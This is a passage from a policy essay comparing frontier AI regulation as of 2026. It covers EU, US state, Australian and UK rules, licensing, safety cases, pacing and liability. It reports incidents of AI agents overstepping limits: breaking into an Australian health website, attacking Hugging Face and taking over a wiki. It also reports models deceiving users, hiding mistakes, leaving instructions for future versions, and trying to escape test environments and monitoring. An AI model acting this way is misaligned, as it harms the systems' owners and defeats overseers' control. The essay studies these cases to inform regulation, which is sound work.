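Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% overall if it copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. On governance, which includes audits and board oversight, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so companies could improve this part of their plans by borrowing what competitors already do. Copying would help less on risk analysis, where the score would be only 39%, compared with a median of 17%, because no company had a thorough method.

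These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The scores also do not measure the quality of the promised tests.

The rankings are less reliable than the general finding. The study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but another assessment, which looked at more than the frameworks, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the researchers had scored. But "as appropriate" is still not a firm promise, so the study still supports the concern about SB 53. A state can achieve little by enforcing a company's promises when the company keeps so much discretion.

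### Congress and the White House accord

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary measures. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is another set of promises that companies wrote for themselves, but no law requires them to keep these.

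Tam describes several bipartisan proposals in Congress for independent audits, incident reporting, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November. The elections that month improved their chances, though perhaps not by much. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. The new members take their seats in January 2027.

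A bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Trump opposes binding rules and could veto the bill. Overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes but expects an override to be very hard.

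Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as requiring developers to protect their models from theft. Congress might also agree on incident reporting, whistleblower protection or a required off switch, and it could attach some measures to spending bills that a president is reluctant to veto. Wiblin wants much stricter regulation, so his doubts that it will pass are more persuasive than optimism would have been.

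A federal testing law would also need staff to carry it out. The government's AI testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Australia's plan

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a restricted part of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a general address that staff checked once a day (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). The direct harm was minor, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable".

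On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate for mandatory protections and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia:

- Keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment.
- Identify and manage serious risks.
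- Allow independent evaluation of their models.
- Notify the government of incidents rapidly.
- Maintain and publish a safety and security framework.
- Respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

Australia's proposal combines outcome-based duties, disclosure and a plan that each company writes itself. It could become screening if companies had to pass the evaluation before launching a model, but the announcement leaves this open. The government has not set a start date or defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or "rapidly". *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that officials are still writing the legislation.

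The government has also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, two of which may conflict. One is to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The other is to explore limits on how officials may use what a company discloses about an incident. Without such limits, the threat of prosecution could discourage companies from looking for incidents or reporting them. But complete immunity would be too generous if a developer had ignored repeated warnings.

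The Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people with the necessary skills would come from, a question that also arose in offshore regulation.

### Britain's ten gaps

Britain has no frontier AI law. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release only when developers agree. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps:

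1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
2. Officials have no legal right of access to models.
3. Developers' safety claims need no independent verification.
4. Controls on training, containment and internal deployment are too weak.
5. Developers need not provide evidence of safety before release.
6. They need not report incidents.
7. Officials lack the power to restrict or halt deployment.
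8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. The rules on liability and compensation are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent checks, pause high-risk training and tests, block a launch and suspend a service. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence, and material changes to a system would require a new assessment. This comes closer to screening than anything now in force. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that their thresholds differ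 and that each developer judges whether it has met its own.

Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the result. Kent had wanted a similar separation for particle colliders. Someone would still have to judge which changes are material, as regulators did with the 737 MAX.

Its largest practical weakness is jurisdiction because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could make safe training a condition of selling a model to British customers, but it could not send an inspector to shut down a computer in Texas. The committee therefore also wants an international agreement, though it says that negotiations must not delay domestic rules.

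A parliamentary committee can only recommend legislation. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* lists his four aims, which include prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on how developers manage risks, but not a power to stop training.

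### The rules compared

The last two rows of the table are plans, and the dashes mark matters that an annual audit does not settle.

| Rule | Main type | Trigger | Training and internal use | Who checks | Incident deadline | Power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Outcome-based, safety plan, disclosure | Offering a model above 10²⁵ calculations in the EU | Partly, mainly for models headed for the market | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | Commission, for models on the market |
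| California SB 53 | Safety plan, disclosure | Developing a model above 10²⁶ calculations | Internal use yes, training as far as the plan covers it | Attorney General | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None specified |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety plan, disclosure | As in California | As in California | State financial regulator and Attorney General | 72 hours | None specified |
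| Illinois SB 315 audits (from 2028) | Check on compliance | Once a year | – | Independent auditor | – | – |
| White House accord | Voluntary safety plan | Signing it | Through the company's own controls | External auditor and board committee | None enforceable | The company |
| Australian plan | Outcome-based, safety plan, disclosure | Operating in Australia | Security controls at every stage | New regulator and AI Safety Institute | "Rapidly" | Not announced |
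| House of Commons committee's proposal | Close to screening | Having a designated high-risk system | Yes | Independent evaluators and new regulator | Mandatory, including near misses | New regulator, including for training |

The legal triggers in force mostly depend on the amount of computing, which officials can check more easily than a model's abilities. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of novelty. A computing threshold would treat GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype that attacked Hugging Face the same way, even though the prototype had extra training in persistence and teamwork.

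### The Hugging Face attack under each rule

On 20 July 2026, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI linked it to its own agents. If the code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches had applied, the company would have had to tell the AI Office by 25 July. But OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so the AI Act's research exemption probably covered it. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI in any case, because its power to impose fines began on 2 August.

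California's reporting deadline would have been 4 August, but it is doubtful that the attack counted as a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, the term covers certain deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents copied private code and hurt nobody. Their unauthorised messages might fit the deception clause, though OpenAI could answer that the agents were only trying to get a passing score. New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, so a similar doubt applies there. If New York's law had been in force and had covered the attack, the report would have been due by 23 July.

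An Illinois auditor might have examined the attack months later. The White House accord did not exist yet, and it sets no enforceable deadline. Australia's planned law might not have required a report either, because the target was not Australian, but it would presumably have covered the break-in at the health website. In that case, when the reporting period begins would matter more than how the law defines "rapidly". Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, and a 72-hour limit that begins on discovery would have allowed that delay.

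All the deadlines in the laws now in force would also have fallen after the damage. Only the House of Commons committee's proposal might have helped earlier, because it would require developers to report near misses and let the regulator pause a test. The agents knocked out an internal service in early July, and OpenAI restarted the tests a few days later. A regulator could have kept the tests on hold only if it had received a report before the restart and had understood the danger better than OpenAI's staff did.

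## Proposals for frontier AI

In Europe and the United States, a company can start training a frontier model without anyone's permission. People who want to change this have mostly borrowed from older industries. Some would make developers run tests and wait for a licence, as drug companies do. Others want a written argument that each training run is safe, a limit on acceptable risk, slower development, or a law that makes developers pay for the damage they cause. Another group would focus less on restraining developers and more on preparing everyone else for failures.

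### Licensing AI like a drug

In 2023 the American academic Gary Marcus asked Congress for an agency like the FDA to evaluate large-scale uses of AI. Such an agency would practise approval regulation, in which a company must run experiments and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may go on. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe how this works for drugs:

1. The company tests a new molecule on animals.
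2. It registers the molecule with the FDA as an investigational drug.
3. In Phase I trials, it gives the drug to people who do not have the disease, to check for basic toxicity.
4. In Phase II and III trials, it tests safety and effectiveness in patients.
5. It sends the FDA a massive file of results, and the FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug.
6. After approval, the FDA can require more trials, monitor side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

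The FDA's testing rules are effective because it can refuse a licence, and a company that tests a drug badly cannot sell it. Drug companies also earn the most from their newest products, so they nearly always have another application on the way and want the FDA to trust them. The best argument for copying this system is that AI developers also depend on a steady supply of new models, so they would have the same reason to want their regulator's trust.

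Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI is a poor fit for drug-style approval for several reasons. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer or customer can change how dangerous a model is by training it further or connecting it to new tools. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. It would also struggle to combine evidence from different users, because two companies may be running quite different versions of a model, whereas thousands of patients take the same drug.

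The harms of AI are also harder to list than those of drugs. Drug reviewers know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they have established ways to measure it. With AI, nobody can be sure that the tests cover the worst danger. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests run before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The regulator might have to approve large training runs, or the data centres where they happen, because waiting until launch may be too late. A thief can steal and use an unreleased model, whereas a rejected drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may also make important safety decisions without knowing much about the model, and a developer in another country may ignore the licensing requirement.

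Even the FDA finds it hard to make companies finish their tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator that granted licences in return for promises of later testing could have the same trouble.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners can notice it, and a regulator could keep track of a small number of developers. Drug regulation developed gradually. In 1906 the US government could remove a bad drug from sale but could not veto a new one. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and started requiring proof that they work in 1962. European countries started with looser rules and later moved towards the American standard, contrary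 to the usual fear of a race to the bottom. In the early draft *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) added that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so governments would lose less by trying one that failed.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a perfect system before starting. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning by experience may fail if society cannot recover from the first serious accident. The incidents of 2026 strengthen their point about timing. A licence required only before sale would not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

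### Who could order a stop

By June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wanted qualified outsiders to test models before release, much as the FAA requires checks on aircraft, and an agency with the power to block a model. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he had previously favoured disclosure rules because the risks were not clear enough for anything more precise.

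Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill with a much weaker power. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In Huber's terms this is standard-setting, because the model stays in use unless the government can prove a serious danger. Amodei's next essay, on 30 November, went further than the draft and proposed that officials also be able to block training and internal use, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.

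WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two rival plans from members of Congress. The plans differ mainly in what officials could stop and how much they would have to prove.

| Proposal | What it could stop | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026 | A company's AI development | When the company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary |
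| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use of a model | When there is a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Federal judge, at the Department of Commerce's request |
| Amodei's November essay | Training, internal use or release | When the risk is unacceptable or safeguards do not match the model's abilities | A public authority |
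| Sanders and Casar's planned bill | Development and deployment of "superintelligence" | Always | Congress, in advance |

Before the Hugging Face attack, officials could hardly have met the test in Anthropic's draft. They would have had to foresee at least a billion dollars of damage from agents that, as far as anyone knew, were doing an exercise. A high standard of proof reasonably protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it works best when there is a record to draw on. Amodei's later version suits a new kind of model better because officials could act when safeguards are missing, without proving that a disaster is near.

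### Safety cases for training runs

A developer could instead make its own argument for each model. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), divided such an argument into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a training run, the parts might look like this:

- **Objective:** keep the chance that an agent reaches an outside system unnoticed below one in 100.
- **Scope:** one model doing a million training tasks in one isolated test environment, with no live internet access.
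- **Argument:** for this to happen, an agent must try to get out, the environment must fail and the monitoring software must miss it.
- **Evidence:** records of earlier training, deliberate attempts to break out, and tests of whether the monitor catches planted examples.

To put invented numbers on the argument, suppose that agents try to get out in one task in 1,000, that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and that the monitor misses one escape in 20. The expected number of unnoticed escapes is:

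1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 = 0.005.

That is about one chance in 200, which meets the objective. But if the evidence for the environment is 1,000 failed break-out attempts, the rule of three supports only an upper limit of 3/1,000 per attempt, which is 30 times the assumed rate. Escapes and missed detections may also be correlated, because an agent clever enough to get out may be better than average at hiding. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, the expected number of undetected escapes rises to 0.05. A reader can find both problems because the developer has written the argument down in steps, which is the main advantage of a safety case over a statement that the company has tested the model and is satisfied.

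OpenAI adopted the idea for its own work after the Hugging Face attack. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

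The guidelines cover the weaknesses that earlier incidents exposed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* reports that developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, use partly trained models to look for ways out of the test environment, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further work if this recognition exceeds a set limit. The guidelines do not cover internal deployment or public release.

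Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. These are useful incentives, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, whereas British oil companies have to persuade an outside regulator. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the plan would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but doubts that it would be enough. He also notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could at least let competitors criticise one another's methods.

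Specialists in the older industries also have objections. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York criticise how safety cases for frontier AI have developed and want to rethink their foundations.

### Whether evidence carries over

The evidence in a safety case may come from a model that differs from the one in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model trained to work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

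A newer model can also be worse than its predecessor. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it deceived users more often than GPT-6 Astra and was more likely to act without permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi. Anyone who had relied on the older model's test results would have been too optimistic about the new one. Tests on the new model caught the problem before release, so the case is a stronger argument against reusing old evidence than against testing.

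OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes collecting new evidence in stages. A model must pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release. During research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet know how the model behaves. Working in stages limits how much uncertainty the company takes on at once, but the early stages are safe only if the isolation holds, which it failed to do in July.

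### Limits on risk and limits on ability

A safety case needs an objective, and someone has to decide how strict that objective should be. A *risk threshold* limits the probability of a given amount of harm, as the FAA does for aircraft and rockets. A *capability threshold* limits what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

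Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a government will accept at most one chance in 10,000 a year that someone uses AI to help release a deadly virus. If 100 people a year seriously try, and each has one chance in 10 million of succeeding without AI, the yearly risk is:

100 × 1/10,000,000 = 1 in 100,000.

A model that made each person ten times more likely to succeed would raise the risk to the limit, so the capability threshold would be a tenfold improvement. A model beyond that threshold would need strong safeguards. But nobody can measure a change from one in 10 million to one in a million by watching people try. Testers have to measure whether a model helps beginners with a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure, or something similar, and then estimate how that relates to the chance of success. If 1,000 people try each year instead of 100, the risk reaches the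 limit even if AI doesn't help them.

Developers use capability thresholds because testing a model's abilities is easier than calculating its risk. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "High" capability means a model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while "Critical" means it could open entirely new ones. A High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity and extended its strictest monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools.

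OpenAI's framework focuses mostly on dangers the company thinks it can measure, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. In 2025 OpenAI put long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards in a separate research category because they did not yet meet the framework's criteria. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined hacking with a good deal of both. A company should research a danger before setting a threshold for it, but a regulator that waited for reliable measurements would have had no threshold for autonomy or undermining safeguards.

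The choice of measurement is still open. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities and having developers prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set level. They suggested basing the limits on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next word one chance in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it one chance in five has a perplexity of 5.

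Perplexity would be a convenient measure because developers can calculate it throughout training. But as OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges, developers cannot easily compare their perplexity values, and the measure does not capture improvements that come from teaching a model to reason in steps. It would also be a poor measure of persistence or teamwork, the qualities that made the July prototype dangerous. Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

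### Certifying a failure rate

For a finished product, a regulator could ask for a measured failure rate. Suppose a developer claims that its office agent takes an unauthorised action in fewer than one task in 1,000. To support the claim, the developer runs the agent on tasks drawn at random from real office work. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure, or about 4,700 in total if the agent fails once. A certificate based on this test would be a sensible requirement for an agent that does similar work every day, as long as the developer retests it when the model or the work changes.

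Random tests are a much weaker guide to the risk from someone who is looking for a failure. If one instruction in 100,000 defeats a safeguard, a random sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of missing it. An attacker who uses software to try a million instructions would expect to find ten. Hiring people to attack the system is therefore a better test of that risk, but their success depends on their skill and time, so their results do not give a failure rate that applies to everyone. A regulator can require both kinds of test but should not combine the results into one number.

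### Starting with principles

Regulators can begin with broad duties if they do not yet know which measurements to require. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) recommends requiring developers to follow high-level safety principles while officials closely supervise how they do it. The officials would write more specific rules as they learned what worked. For example, a principle might require developers to prevent agents from reaching outside systems, and a later rule might require them to disconnect every training environment from the live internet, which an inspector can check.

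The recommendation rests on three stated assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are still new, and developers are best placed to improve them. The first two still seem right. The third is partly right. OpenAI and Anthropic found and fixed many of their own weaknesses in 2026, but they did so after an attack or a disclosure had shown them where to look. The company best placed to invent a safeguard is also not necessarily the best judge of whether it needs one.

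Some principles are already turning into rules. OpenAI disclosed in November that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and that, since the September pause, it has built a central control that can, within 35 seconds, stop research models from producing further output. A legislator could already require both, at least for large developers. If it did so too early, developers might fall into the compliance mentality of the North Sea before Piper Alpha. Schuett and colleagues' approach avoids this only if the general duty stays in force alongside the specific rules, and if the regulator has enough skilled staff to supervise it. They wanted governments to build up that staff urgently, whichever rules they chose.

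### Pausing or pacing development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading developers did not pause, but some of their chief executives later called for a slowdown. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, supported it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued for continued rapid development.

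Amodei opposes a complete pause. His November essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026), called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He prefers to slow development enough for safety research to keep up.

Amodei's most specific proposal concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with no human involvement. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one's abilities. Regulators could extend the wait, during which the developer could still use the model for safety research. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear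 reactor.

The comparison makes sense if each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose the first generation takes 100 days to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations would then take:

100 + 50 + 25 + … ≈ 200 days.

Most of the progress would happen in the last few weeks, when people would have almost no time to check anything. Waiting 75 days between generations would add 675 days (9 × 75), so the last models would arrive more than two months apart instead of hours or days apart. Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days, which would add 126 days.

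The rule has two weaknesses. A developer could use older models to keep improving the next one during the wait, so the real delay might be shorter. It could also avoid the wait by calling a new model a small update, and officials would then have to judge how much the model had changed. Still, regulators would find it easier to enforce a date than to judge whether a model is safe.

Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and the model's behaviour. It says it will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by then. Like OpenAI during its pauses, Anthropic sets the condition and decides whether it has met it. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that Amodei himself argues against relying on such choices because a single company breaking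 ranks is enough to put the public at risk.

### Objections to slowing down

Some critics consider pacing far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their summary defines it partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", and partly as AI able to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. The first part could cover existing systems, depending on which abilities count and which humans they are compared with. The second part describes the real fear much better, but nobody can test for it safely. A ban needs a limit that officials can check before the dangerous system exists, such as a cap on computing power, and that limit would also stop some harmless models.

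President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". He also argues that strict rules could let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In response to this concern, Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and Chinese remote access to data centres, so that American companies have time to be careful. If those controls worked, they would also allow time for a short pause, so his objection to pausing depends on how long the pause would last. If they failed, even his slower pace could be risky. When both stopping and continuing have a terrible worst case, a precautionary principle like Gardiner's does not favour either.

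Slowing down also has a price. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and that its new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing it covered. The public may lose much more. Suppose that AI would lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year, and that a pause delayed them by six months. The pause would cost 50,000 lives. With about eight billion people alive, it would still save more lives than it cost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than:

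50,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 160,000.

People who think the danger is real will find that target easy to meet, but those who think it is imaginary will see only the 50,000 deaths. A pause lowers the risk only if somebody uses the time well. OpenAI used its 11-day pause to find and close ways out of its test environments. A six-month pause with no such task might leave developers with the same safety problems and more unused chips. Like the Asilomar moratorium, a pause on AI would need a defined scope and a way to end.

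### Regulating the company

Several of these difficulties come from having to decide which model to regulate. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), proposed regulating developers instead, for example those that spend more than a set amount on AI research. The rules would apply to everything the company does, including prototypes and internal tools, and would not depend on whether a particular model counts as new.

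Anthropic's proposed rules combine the two approaches. They would apply to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside these companies with nearly the same access as employees, an arrangement he compares to bank supervision.

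The Standard's report gives a good reason to have evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI officials knew in the spring of 2026 that the company's agents had taken over a disused German wiki site, but did not disclose it because they did not consider it a security incident. Reuters revealed it in September. OpenAI has since promised regular reports on unexpected behaviour, and the first six included cases of models hiding mistakes and leaving instructions for future versions of themselves. An evaluator inside the company could have seen these cases without waiting for anyone to decide they were worth reporting.

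A company-based rule can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. A start-up that spent $900 million a year on research and earned $400 million would fall outside Anthropic's criteria, however capable its model was. This matters more as training gets cheaper. Anthropic proposes to address this by reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing the computing threshold with one based on ability. An ability threshold would bring back the measurement problem, but it would serve only as a backup.

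Bank supervision also takes many more people than AI regulators have. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Supervising a handful of frontier developers would take far fewer, but they would have to understand work that changes every few months. Developers can pay such people much more than a government can. Examiners who spend years inside one company may also come to share its view of the risks, as critics of the FCA's sandbox feared.

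### Liability and insurance

A government can also leave the choice of safeguards to developers and make them pay when something goes wrong. Under ordinary American negligence law, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is hard with a new technology because nobody has settled what reasonable care involves. For activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with explosives, courts apply *strict liability*, meaning that whoever does them must pay for the harm even if they were careful. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed treating the training and deployment of advanced AI this way.

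The best argument for strict liability is that it works even if the regulator doesn't know which precautions are best. Suppose a training run has one chance in 1,000 of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected cost is $10 million, so a developer that must pay for the damage has a reason to buy any safeguard that removes the risk for less than that. It also has a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of.

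But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the possible damage is $10 trillion and the developer is worth $100 billion, it can lose only 1% of the harm it could cause, so it will spend too little on preventing the worst outcomes. After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no court to sue in. Weil proposed letting courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for the risk while they still can. A court would then have to estimate how likely the accident was to become a catastrophe. The same unknown probability makes AI difficult to regulate directly, though an actual near miss gives a judge more evidence than a forecast does.

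Weil also proposed requiring developers to carry insurance. An insurer that might have to pay would want to inspect the developer, and could charge less for better safeguards. However, insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and the failure rates that AISI and Anthropic measured differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. Insurers also limit how much they will pay, so someone else has to bear the remaining cost of a disaster, as taxpayers mostly do for rocket launches.

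Politicians have started to take up the idea. Representative Ro Khanna wants both civil liability and criminal penalties for developers whose AI breaks the law, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Amodei would keep existing liability law, so a company that followed every safety rule could still have to pay for harm caused by carelessness. This is more cautious than Weil's proposal because the victim would still have to prove carelessness, but it avoids the mistake of letting a safety certificate shield developers from lawsuits. A developer that knows about a danger the rules have missed should have a reason to deal with it.

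### Resilience before restraint

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments should not concentrate on controlling models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions take a long time to adopt new tools. That would leave time to notice problems and adapt. They also point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, so defences make more sense where the email arrives. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that tools designed for measurable risks can deal with AI's uncertain ones, and favours adapting to problems as they appear over restricting AI in advance.

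This develops Wildavsky's case for resilience and is partly persuasive. Better computer security protects people from criminals, foreign governments and runaway agents, whichever is the main threat. Strict licensing could also leave a few companies in control of the technology, so that a mistake at one of them would affect everybody. Restraint can delay these defences too. NTV reports that Anthropic used its own models to find more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal networks, and other organisations may want to do the same.

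The incidents of 2026 are evidence both for and against relying on resilience. Hugging Face discovered and disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so the victim's defences worked better than the developer's monitoring. But two of the first three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed until Anthropic looked. Slow adoption also offers little protection in such cases, because the agents did the damage during testing, before any customer had used them.

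Resilience is weakest against harms that spread faster than people can respond, or that nobody survives. Wildavsky made an exception for the most dangerous evils, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AI has been shown to be one of them. They worry that restrictions meant to prevent a very uncertain catastrophe would be sure to do harm by concentrating power. The measures they prefer, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, are worth having even if the worst fears about AI are wrong. Anthropic's framework includes investment in the same defences alongside its controls on developers, and a government could pay for these defences without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.
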